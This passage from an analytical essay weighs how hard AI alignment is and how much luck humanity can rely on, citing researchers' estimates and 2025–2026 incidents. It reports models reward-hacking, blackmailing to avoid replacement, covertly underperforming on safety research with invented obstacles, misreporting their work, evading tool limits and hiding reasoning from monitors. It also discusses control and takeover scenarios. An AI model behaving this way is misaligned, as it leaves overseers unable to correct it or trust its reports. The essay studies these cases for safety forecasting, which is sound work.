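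P versus NP is the hardest problem to fit on a scale of total work. Dearnaley guesses that solving it might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, which is similar to steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo, but Olah placed it further along the scale than both. As Dearnaley acknowledges, the scale stops measuring the amount of work after Apollo. It then measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which governments can't get simply by hiring more people.

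Dearnaley suggests that people are more likely to rate alignment about as hard as P versus NP if they believe that most current work won't help to control superintelligent AI, and that success requires an abstract advance that few people are working on or that nobody has thought of yet. He doubts both, because safety in most fields comes from adding layers of precautions and fixing their faults. He expects alignment to resemble air safety more than cryptography. But air safety also depended on a theory of how air flows, and he can't rule out that alignment needs a theory that doesn't exist yet.

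This matters to the earlier calculation, which treats person-years as interchangeable. Doubling the number of researchers roughly doubles the useful work if alignment is like Apollo, but if it is like P versus NP, most of the new researchers may be working on the wrong thing. A forecaster can estimate the two cases separately, counting only the relevant research in the second. If only 500 of the past 10,000 person-years were relevant (an invented figure), the lack of success so far would be very weak evidence about whether the problem is soluble.

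### Failing at an easy problem

Michael Dickens disputes how much an easier alignment problem would improve the chance of survival. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, he argues that people would probably die even if alignment were that easy. He was answering Hubinger, who wrote that developers could fail even if they only need to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, but that he doesn't expect them to.

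Dickens gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot neglected to include brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly crashed the vehicle into a wall. Dickens asks us to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake will kill us. Engineers eventually made steam vehicles work, but they could learn from crashes. We may not get a second attempt if a superintelligent AI escapes control.

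He describes two ways this could happen. In one, developers align an AI that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone, then build a stronger one. Their methods fail on the new system because of problems they could have fixed with a little more work, but the system is clever enough to pass their tests and escape before they notice. In the other, the leading company knows how to align its system but doesn't take the time, either because it fears a competitor or because its head wants more power.

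Many developers hope that aligned AI of about human ability will work out how to align its successors. Dickens worries less about this plan if alignment is easy, but nobody has tried it, and failure could still kill everyone. If alignment is easy and the methods also work on superintelligent systems, he thinks we are probably okay, though his off-the-cuff estimate is still a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI.

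Several people replied that Dickens had misread the scale. They argued that having to succeed on the first attempt would be part of what makes alignment hard, so a world where developers must do so isn't a steam-engine world. One commenter instead took the scale to measure the total person-hours needed, however people spend them. On that reading Dickens's objection holds, because a problem could take little total work and still allow no mistakes at the end.

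Another reply is that failure may not be so likely, because superintelligent AI will probably resemble slightly weaker systems that developers have already trained and tested many times. New problems could appear at any step, but that doesn't mean a fatal one probably will. One commenter agrees that the risk is unacceptably high, but points out that this is a much weaker claim than saying failure is more likely than not.

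Researchers who have become more optimistic often make a similar argument. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because progress has been smooth and new models are expensive. Leike also thinks safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because present models aren't really superhuman. Even if both are right about the past few years, Dickens could still be right about the step that matters most.

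These replies weaken the claim that we would probably die in a steam-engine world, but how much work a problem needs is still a separate question from whether people will do that work properly in time. The replies also don't address the case of a company that knows what to do and doesn't do it. A forecaster can include the danger of having only one attempt in the difficulty of alignment, as one reply does, or leave it out, as another does, as long as they count it once. The table below puts it in a separate column, which gives the chance that people succeed at each level of difficulty.

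| Difficulty (invented figures) | Credence | Chance of success at this difficulty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Steam engine | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Apollo | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| P versus NP | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Impossible | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to about 48%, close to the 50% that the moderate optimist gave alignment. If Dickens persuades us to lower the chance of success in the steam-engine row from 80% to 40%, the total falls to about 36%, although we haven't changed our minds about how hard alignment is.

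These chances of success should be somewhat lower in the four-path calculation, where no ban has held, because companies are then more likely to race and to hurry as Dickens fears. If even his best case carries a 10% risk of extinction, alignment has at most a 90% chance of success under any distribution of difficulty, and 90% is the figure the strong optimist assumed.

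## Alignment by default or by effort

Some people expect alignment to happen "by default", but they disagree about how much work that phrase leaves for anyone to do.

### Three claims with one name

The boldest claim is that alignment needs no safety work, because training an AI system to be capable will also give it goals acceptable to people.

A more cautious claim is that ordinary commercial work is enough to align AI. Customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files, so companies will fix these faults to sell their products, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Below, "alignment by default" means this claim.

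The most cautious claim is that today's methods will be enough if people carefully extend them to stronger systems. Extending them still takes work, and much of it may come from people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

If alignment needs no safety work, then commercial work is enough, and if commercial work is enough, so is a careful extension of today's methods. A person should therefore be at least as confident in the more cautious claims as in the bolder ones.

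| What alignment needs (invented figures) | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 3% | 3% |
| Ordinary commercial work | 22% | 25% |
| Today's methods, carefully extended | 30% | 55% |
| New methods, or nothing would work | 45% | 100% |

Somebody with these views could put the chance that alignment is "easy" at 3%, 25% or 55%, depending on what they count as easy. In the third row's scenario, which has a 30% chance, humanity survives only if people do the careful work, so most of that 30% belongs under deliberate effort.

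Garriga-Alonso, one of the optimists from the previous section, argues for the most cautious of these claims in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, though the title suggests a bolder one. He wants people to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment" and thinks present tools will probably be enough. In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he adds that we would be in terrible shape if everyone working on alignment quit now.

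The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks people could build safe AI but companies won't do it without regulation. According to Transformer, he thinks companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk society accepts from nuclear reactors. He could agree with Garriga-Alonso about what is technically possible and still reject alignment by default.

### The case that alignment is easy

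In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. AlphaGo Zero, one of the most impressive systems of the time, had learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone could teach a system like that what people care about. Language models, by contrast, start by learning to predict vast amounts of human writing, which is hard to do without some grasp of what people want and what they think is wrong.

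John Wentworth made an early version of this argument in 2020, in *Alignment By Default*. He pointed out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about trees, but it would be very hard to find the part that corresponds to "tree". In neural networks that learn by prediction, a single artificial neuron or a simple pattern of activity often corresponds to "tree". Wentworth explained this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps the information about a thing that matters far away from it and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule. A system with limited computing power needs concepts like this to make predictions. He gave a 70% chance that such systems would also form a simple internal representation of human values.

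A system that represents human values doesn't necessarily pursue them. Developers then train it on data about what people want, which is always an imperfect stand-in. The system might use the concept of human values it already has, or it might learn to produce whatever the people collecting the data will approve of. Wentworth thought the first result required data good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people had collected it. He warned that such data might not exist. He gave this step a 10% to 20% chance if the earlier one succeeded. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7% to 14%, and his overall estimate was about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run.

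Language models have since made Wentworth's 70% look too low, but raising it to 100% would raise the product only to between 10% and 20%. On his figures, a model that understands human values is still unlikely to act on them, so anyone much more optimistic needs evidence that it will.

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They were optimistic partly because developers can look inside a neural network, choose what it learns from and adjust its rewards to a degree that is impossible with a human being. Steven Byrnes, who reports the 1% figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic.

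There is now a longer record of what happens when developers use that control. Until about 2024, reinforcement learning played a fairly small part in training language models. Scaling it up could have taught them to pursue goals of their own and deceive people, and at first this seemed to be happening. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests for its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. In 2025 he sent his colleagues at Anthropic a worried memo that he now thinks was mistaken.

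Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing, in which one AI system puts a model into situations that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges what it does. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. In Anthropic's tests, some extra training material almost eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour. Leike calls auditing very imperfect but the best measure available. He also points out that if behaviour is this easy to change, somebody could easily make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

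Garriga-Alonso makes the fullest case for optimism. He argues first that many apparent examples of dishonesty are attempts to please. In an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, a model acting as a stock trader received a tip about a merger, along with hints that the firm was counting on it. It illegally traded on the tip and covered this up. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had reasonably inferred that its managers wanted this. The rate of such behaviour was nearly 100% when instructions strongly encouraged it and nearly 0% when they strongly discouraged it.

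He also cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a detector to recognise lying from a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for not setting it off. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. The model could instead have learned to lie without triggering the detector, and Garriga-Alonso was surprised that such a simple method worked. Other detectors may not work as well, especially if developers train against them for longer.

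Garriga-Alonso argues that present models aren't capable of hiding their intentions, in answer to the objection that they behave well because they aren't yet capable of taking over. He says that nobody has seen a model plan to take over the world in its written reasoning. He expects each aligned generation to help people align the next, which will be only slightly more capable once trained and less capable for most of its training. He thinks people can therefore give the new model good values early and keep them in place.

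### The case that alignment is hard

Hubinger agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers have hardly encountered the problems that would make alignment difficult.

The first is outer alignment, which he describes as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than we are. When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was bad, they can correct the model and try again, but they can't do this once its actions become too complex for them to understand. Leike agrees and says improving a model would then feel like raising its score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks where success is hard to define, and made little progress.

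Inner alignment is the problem of making models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Early in 2024, Hubinger described three ways this could go wrong and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem.

| Source of misaligned goals | Estimate, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
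| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in an easy form |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Has hardly been put to the test |

If we take the middle of each range and treat the three as independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic was about 37% in 2024. Lowering the first to 3% and leaving the others unchanged reduces the total only to about 34%. The good news about text prediction therefore makes little difference to the total, because Hubinger never thought most of the danger came from text prediction.

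The second problem is clearer if we think of a language model as able to play many characters, or personas. Reinforcement learning favours the ones that do well at the tasks. The misaligned personas seen so far resembled villainous AIs from fiction. Hubinger says they were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions and misbehaved in invented scenarios. A weak model imitates a real superintelligence badly, so training doesn't favour that persona. He expects that as models improve, training will favour personas based on the model's guess about how a superintelligence would really behave. A misaligned persona of that kind could be much better at hiding.

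Garriga-Alonso doubts this, because no human writing comes from a real superintelligence. Drawing out a superintelligent persona would take a great deal of selection, and he thinks the result would probably be incoherent. Hubinger answers that developers will apply a great deal of selection.

Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks. Companies would pay a lot for an AI that could run a business for years, and an AI that does this well has to gain money and influence and avoid being switched off. Enough of this training may produce a system with consistent long-term goals of its own. Such a system would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep those goals from being changed. Rewarding good results then couldn't correct the goals, because the system's results would already be good. Hubinger mentions Vending-Bench, a test in which AI models run a simulated business, as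 a sign of where training is heading.

This argument depends on whether a system with long-term goals would want to stop its developers from changing them. Garriga-Alonso accepts that most of the agents we could describe mathematically would, but says that developers don't pick agents at random. They start with a model that has already learned many human ideas, and can teach it early on to accept correction. Hubinger thinks good starting values are not enough if training later rewards seeking power, because only values compatible with seeking power will survive.

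Hubinger also doubts Garriga-Alonso's view that people can make many mistakes and still avoid catastrophe, because a misaligned model wouldn't need to overpower everyone by itself. If people use it to help design its successor, it could sabotage their safety research and pass on its own goals, leaving the takeover to a later, more capable system.

### How much good behaviour should change our minds

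Bayes' theorem gives the credence we should have in easy alignment after seeing some evidence:

P(easy | evidence) = P(easy) × P(evidence | easy) / P(evidence)

Suppose we start with a 40% credence that alignment is easy, and we expect current models to behave well 95% of the time if it is easy and 70% of the time if it is hard (all the figures in this part are invented). The chance of seeing good behaviour is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 80%. After seeing it, our credence in easy alignment should be 0.38 / 0.8, or 47.5%. If we instead saw models pass a test that they pass 90% of the time if alignment is easy and only 20% of the time if it is hard, our credence should rise from 40% to 75%.

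| Evidence | Chance if easy | Chance if hard | Credence in "easy" if models pass | Credence in "easy" if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good behaviour | 95% | 70% | 47.5% | 10% |
| A more demanding test | 90% | 20% | 75% | 8% |

Good behaviour raises the first figure by only 7.5 points, while bad behaviour lowers it by 30. The changes differ in size because we already expected good behaviour, not because we are biased towards pessimism.

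Anthropic warns that the worst worlds may at first look like the best ones. We can account for this by assuming that problems show up early in half of the worlds where alignment is hard. In the other half, they stay hidden until AI is very powerful, so current models behave exactly as well as they would if alignment were easy.

| World | Credence before | Chance of good behaviour | Credence after |
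|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Hard, and problems show early | 30% | 45% | 17% |
| Hard, and problems stay hidden | 30% | 95% | 36% |

The average for the two hard worlds is still 70%, so the credence in easy alignment is the same as before. But good behaviour has also raised the probability of the worst world, from 30% to 36%, and only the world in the middle row has become less likely.

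This limits how much we can learn by watching more models. If we treated ten well-behaved models as independent evidence, each with a 95% chance of behaving well if alignment is easy and a 70% chance if it isn't, our credence in easy alignment would reach 93%. In the version with three worlds it could never pass 57%, because good behaviour is equally likely in the first row's world, which has a prior of 40%, and the last row's, which has a prior of 30%.

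David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a much bigger change in January 2026. Transformer reports that he cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. A change that large requires evidence that is 8 to 19 times as probable if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does. He was impressed by how well aligned current models are, and is optimistic about using AI to supervise AI. In the three-world example, good behaviour can at most double the odds that alignment is easy, so Dalrymple must either think the hidden kind of failure is much less likely than the example assumes or have other strong evidence.

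A test is more informative if a model with hidden misalignment would fail it. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw, creating what they call a model organism, and see whether auditors who don't know about the flaw can find it. If the auditors nearly always succeed, then finding no flaw in a normal model is stronger evidence that it is aligned. Hubinger also favours looking inside models, because a more capable model will be better at acting well during a test but not obviously better at not thinking about the test. Even these methods may miss a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

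### Evidence from recent experiments

Researchers at Anthropic found that when a model learned to reward-hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it, it also became misaligned in other ways that nobody had trained into it. They used the same kinds of training environment that Anthropic uses for its commercial models. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misalignment decreased. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had been learning to see itself as bad because it cheated, and that the new instruction stopped it from drawing that conclusion.

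The experiment counts against the claim that alignment needs no safety work, since ordinary training produced serious misalignment by accident. It is much less useful for choosing between the other two claims and Hubinger's view. Optimists can point out that the remedy was simple. For Hubinger, this is still an easy case, because people could see that the model was misaligned and check whether the remedy had worked.

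A later finding at OpenAI is harder to dismiss in this way. As Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing strangely poor work on safety and alignment. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. The researchers gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as making AI more capable. The gap grew by half when the researchers instructed Astra to be careful. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not shown this behaviour.

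In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misaligned. If Astra was hiding an intention, this weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument that models can't yet do so. Marcus Williams, who worked on the evaluation, says there is no evidence of a strategy. He suggests that the model treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. This is plausible because safety research often involves work such as writing deceptive prompts.

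The size of the update depends on how natural that explanation seems. Someone who thinks such a result has a 30% chance if alignment is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard would lower their probability of easy alignment from 40% to 31% (again with invented figures). Someone who thinks the chances are 5% and 30% would lower it to 10%. Whatever the explanation, a model that quietly does worse on safety research slows that research down. Ordinary customers would also be unlikely to notice this fault, so companies have less commercial reason to fix it than to fix lying or deleting files.

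Tests can also mislead if models recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in similar cases during real use. Models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests. Many people would expect the opposite, that a model behaves better when it knows someone is watching. OpenAI thinks part of the explanation is what a model believes the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle. The tests were still useful for ranking models, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

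Leike has similar evidence from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed a set of training data that was making the model suspect it was being tested, and the finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned. If suspicion had been the main reason for good behaviour, we would expect removing the data to increase misbehaviour. Both results suggest that the progress so far is not just a result of models recognising tests. But they concern misbehaviour that researchers can recognise, and a model with a reason to hide something serious might act differently.

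### What developers conclude about their own models

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because uncertainty had grown after models broke out of cybersecurity tests. Unexpected bad behaviour should cause this kind of update. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". It also reported that, without the extra safeguards used in the product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of AI agents, though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. In November, Mythos 5.2 was also rated "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

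Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the reasoning behind the rating. One of its main claims is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and tests of the finished models. Each source alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

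That is reasonable if the four sources could not all be wrong for the same reason. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose we start with a 20% credence in hidden misalignment, and each source is three times as likely to look reassuring without hidden misalignment as with it. Four independent, reassuring sources would reduce our credence to about 0.3%. If they all shared one blind spot, they would count as a single source and reduce it only to about 8%. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes some possible blind spots. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, their hidden abilities may be stronger, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow.

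Most of the misbehaviour developers have reported looks like excessive persistence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI began publishing similar cases in September, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports from the previous six months.

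These cases are misalignment, because the models did things people had not intended. But a model that goes too far to finish its task is different from Hubinger's system with secret long-term goals, and we could expect to see the first kind whether or not the second ever appears. So these cases are better evidence that alignment takes work than that it will fail.

The same fault helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up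 early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to train a model both to push through obstacles and to stay within its limits.

OpenAI found faults that would have bothered its users and gave up a valuable launch because of them, which is some support for alignment by default. But the model had become less well aligned as it became more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that capability brings safety without extra effort. This decline in alignment also interrupts the steady improvement that Leike and Garriga-Alonso saw in 2025. We also can't attribute OpenAI's decision to commercial motives alone, since the company was under public pressure after the July attack on Hugging Face and employs people whose job is to prevent catastrophe.

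OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at keeping its written reasoning from alerting monitors. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

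The scores are at least weaker evidence than they were. If models' awareness of tests raised the chance of good behaviour from 70% to 90% in worlds where alignment is hard, seeing good behaviour would raise a 40% credence in easy alignment to only 41%, instead of 47.5%. OpenAI accepts the general point, saying that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

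## What luck means and how much it can carry

Luck here means favourable facts or events that nobody brought about in order to prevent catastrophe. Alignment by default is luck under this definition, because companies that fix faults to please their customers would be preventing a catastrophe by accident. Anna and Ben both gave an 80% chance of survival in the first section, but luck made up 72 percentage points of Anna's estimate and only 20 of Ben's.

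### Settled facts and future events

Some luck concerns facts that are already settled, although nobody knows them yet. If powerful AI is easy to align, or impossible to build, that is already true today, and people can discover it but can't change it.

Other luck depends on future events. An accident might frighten governments while AI is still too weak to do lasting harm, or the most careful developer might happen to be in the lead when it matters most. People can change the odds of these events, and if they do so to prevent a catastrophe, some of the credit belongs to deliberate effort.

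The difference affects what we should conclude from surviving for a while. Suppose Carla and Dev both give humanity a 50% chance of surviving the first century of powerful AI (all figures here are invented). Carla thinks either alignment is easy for every system or the first powerful system will kill everyone within a few years, and she considers the two equally likely. Dev thinks every decade brings a separate 6.7% risk of extinction. If humanity gets through the first decade, Carla should become certain that it will survive the century, while Dev's estimate should rise only to 54%.

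### Karnofsky's "Success without dignity"

In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said he still felt pretty good about his 2023 post "Success without dignity". The title is a reply to Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is doomed but should at least put up a good fight. Karnofsky thinks humanity might survive even if it puts up a terrible one. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and the president, so he has a large financial stake in the company.

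The post assumes very little effort. In its scenario, the research fields and communities concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow beyond their size and influence in early 2023, and they produce no highly surprising insights. Karnofsky gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover in this scenario. His estimate leaves out other dangers, such as people misusing AI.

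Karnofsky's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, and other estimates for similar conditions are higher. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of takeover at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort, which leaves a 25% chance of avoiding it. Christiano's figure for no effort at all was about 50%, though it covered only takeover by systems that humans build. Karnofsky's conditions are milder than either, since the researchers of 2023 would keep working.

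Karnofsky divided the problem into two steps. The first, which he called the initial alignment problem, is to build AI of roughly human ability that is safe enough to use. He expected developers to train it to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, with people judging the results. He thought danger was likely by default but not certain, because it depended on four things that are hard to predict. The last column of the table separates settled facts from future events.

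| What matters | The lucky case | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate the rewards are | The AI can rarely score better by deceiving or overpowering its supervisors | Mostly developers' choices |
| What the AI learns from the rewards | It learns to do what its supervisors hope for, not whatever earns the most reward | Mostly settled facts |
| What people reward | They approve each step, not just the final result | Mostly developers' choices |
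| Whether capable AI tends to form ambitious goals | It can be capable without trying to maximise anything | Mostly settled facts |

Karnofsky also listed precautions that might work without any new breakthrough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous. People would investigate a random sample of these arguments in depth so that the watchdogs don't learn to make false ones. Developers could search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves, even if their only motive is to avoid lawsuits. They could train a model on its own internal states, although this might teach it to hide what it is thinking. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is a small success for this last approach.

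In a private document that 80,000 Hours quotes, Karnofsky imagines being such an AI. If three other AI systems were watching him and somebody was probing his brain, even somewhat effectively, he would think a takeover was pretty hopeless.

The second step is the deployment problem. Even after safe human-level AI exists, somebody may build a more advanced system that is less safe, or build one carelessly. But by then, safe AI systems could be doing a lot of research on how to align AI, measure the danger and enforce rules. Karnofsky thinks a few months of this could amount to thousands or even millions of person-years of work. Other AI systems would meanwhile be speeding up the development of more dangerous AI, but he argues that safety research wouldn't have to keep pace for long, because one decisive result could be enough. That result might be a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts,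 or a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to impose strict standards. AI might also become so good at finding and fixing security flaws that people could contain even very capable systems.

Any of these could make misaligned systems rare compared with aligned ones. Karnofsky expects the side with most of the resources to win, just as the police usually keep order even though criminals work under fewer restrictions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that this might not hold where recklessness is an advantage. An attacker with a biological weapon may need far fewer resources than the defenders, and a country at risk of losing a war may hand military power to AI before it is comfortable doing so.

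The 2023 claim was modest. A chance of about 32% at each of the two steps, with the second conditional on success at the first, is enough for 10% overall. By 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky put the chance of things going well at roughly 50% even if humanity remained reckless, which requires about 71% at each step.

His examples from history show how hard it can be to separate luck from effort. He thinks most of the policy response to COVID-19 was useless or harmful, but vaccines arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger. He also says that cheap solar power may rescue a world that has handled climate change terribly. But in the 2023 post he guessed that subsidies were a large part of why solar power had recently advanced. To the extent that governments paid those subsidies to limit climate change, cheap solar power is a success for deliberate effort, even if most other policies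 failed. The vaccines weren't pure luck either, since people developed them to stop the disease, so in both cases the luck was that a limited effort was enough.

### Whether luck should be the default assumption

Karnofsky thinks people should assume that luck could be enough unless somebody shows otherwise. He argues that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, and that assuming people make little effort to prevent it doesn't narrow down the future very much. Anyone who says luck could not be enough would have to be nearly certain of one particular outcome.

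But whether an outcome looks specific depends on how we describe it. Soares treats survival as the narrow target and thinks most possible futures contain ruin. The argument does mean that anyone who puts the chance of survival close to zero needs to justify that estimate, but we can't use it to decide whether the right figure is 15% or 80%.

One commenter on the post agreed about who has the burden of proof, but thought the default was weaker than Karnofsky did. The commenter argued that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects. Social media companies made little effort to stop their products from harming society, and the commenter said the same of the food industry and obesity, and of online dating and single parenthood. On this view, humanity has never had much control over technological progress, so a good future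 requires a radical change for the better, and expecting that to happen by luck seems far-fetched.

This record supports Karnofsky's assumption that people will handle AI badly. It is weaker evidence against his conclusion, because none of those technologies ended civilisation. He makes the same point about the industrial revolution, which also did a lot of harm. The commenter is partly asking for wise and compassionate people to end up in control of the future, which goes beyond survival. Still, obesity and social media are poor guides to a technology that might resist correction.

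Another commenter considered how other animals fared when humans became much more intelligent than them. Cats have done well, and rats and raccoons have done fine although nobody intended it. Pigs and chickens live in terrible conditions, and other human species died out. Someone replied that the result depends on which comparison we choose, and the same problem affects the comparison with past technologies. The commenter who raised the lack of foresight also thought that we can't learn much from general arguments like these, and that our estimates should depend mostly on how hard alignment is and how fast AI improves.

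### The change in how developers train models

Karnofsky drew some of his hope from the way developers trained the best models in early 2023. Nearly all of the training was text prediction and only a tiny amount was reinforcement learning, so it seemed possible to reward the model accurately and give it few chances to benefit from deception. He correctly guessed that these conditions would get worse.

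xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. It ran this training on a cluster of 200,000 chips. SemiAnalysis, an analysts' newsletter, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis therefore attributes 18 months of improvement to reinforcement learning and other training done after the base model was complete.

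Developers may move further in this direction as they use more computing power. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to the results of training runs and predicts that the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning rises with the total. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, gives a reason to expect the growth to slow down. He finds that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the improvement that comes from letting a model use 100 times as much computing power to answer. Such increases were practical because developers started with so little reinforcement learning, and he expects them to become impractical soon. Even if the growth stopped, developers would still be using more than the tiny amounts of 2023.

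Karnofsky replied in 2025 that he had always expected reinforcement learning to become important, but in a worse form. He thought companies would give an AI a very open-ended task, such as making money by any means over a long period, and reward it for the result. An AI trained that way would learn that gathering power first helps it succeed. Instead, developers were getting surprisingly far with short tasks whose results are easy to check, mostly in programming.

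He compares this to a person who has spent a whole career as a software engineer. That person may have learned to cheat sometimes and to play office politics, but probably hasn't learned to want to rule the world. Under natural selection, by contrast, humans had about 80 years to pursue one goal by any means, yet turned out only partly power-seeking. If short tasks are enough to produce AI that can do AI research, he thinks the AI may never come to want power, and could then help people train its successors safely.

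So his hope now depends on how long and open-ended the tasks are, rather than on how much reinforcement learning there is. He said he was not at all confident that the tasks would stay short. As Hubinger argues, companies have a strong commercial reason to lengthen them.

In the same interview, Karnofsky said researchers had looked for models that tried to get money for themselves or set up a copy that nobody could shut down, and had found none. The incidents of 2026 come closer to this behavior, but most look more like excessive persistence at a task than ambition.

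Karnofsky also became more hopeful because he thinks AI has moved through the range of human ability more slowly than some earlier writers expected. They thought it would go from the level of a chimpanzee to far beyond Einstein almost at once, because the differences between humans are so small by comparison. AI passed the lower end of human ability around 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and two and a half years later it was clever enough to be worth studying but still too weak to take over. The slower pace was a lucky fact about the technology, and it let researchers watch real models misbehave and test remedies on them.

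Over the same period he became more disappointed with how people were responding to AI. Moderate attempts at regulation had met with fierce hostility, and he rated humanity's handling of it close to 0 out of 10. If the response gets worse while the chance of success goes up, luck must account for more of that chance.

### Three objections at less than 50% each

In 2023, Karnofsky considered three objections to his argument. He found all of them plausible but thought each was less than 50% likely to be right.

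One objection is that AI may improve so fast that people face vastly superhuman systems before they have any aligned human-level ones to help them. Karnofsky himself expected very rapid progress, with perhaps only months between human-level AI and something far more capable. He thought it would be more dangerous if AI research made each system much cleverer than if it mainly increased the number of systems. He found it hard to say which was more likely, but guessed that each system would become much cleverer.

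Another objection, from Soares, is that even human-level ability may require ambitious goals that conflict with ours. Karnofsky answers that many people would like to rule the world but don't try, because they can't succeed and would rather get on with their lives. AI with similarly mixed motives could do useful work while too weak to take over.

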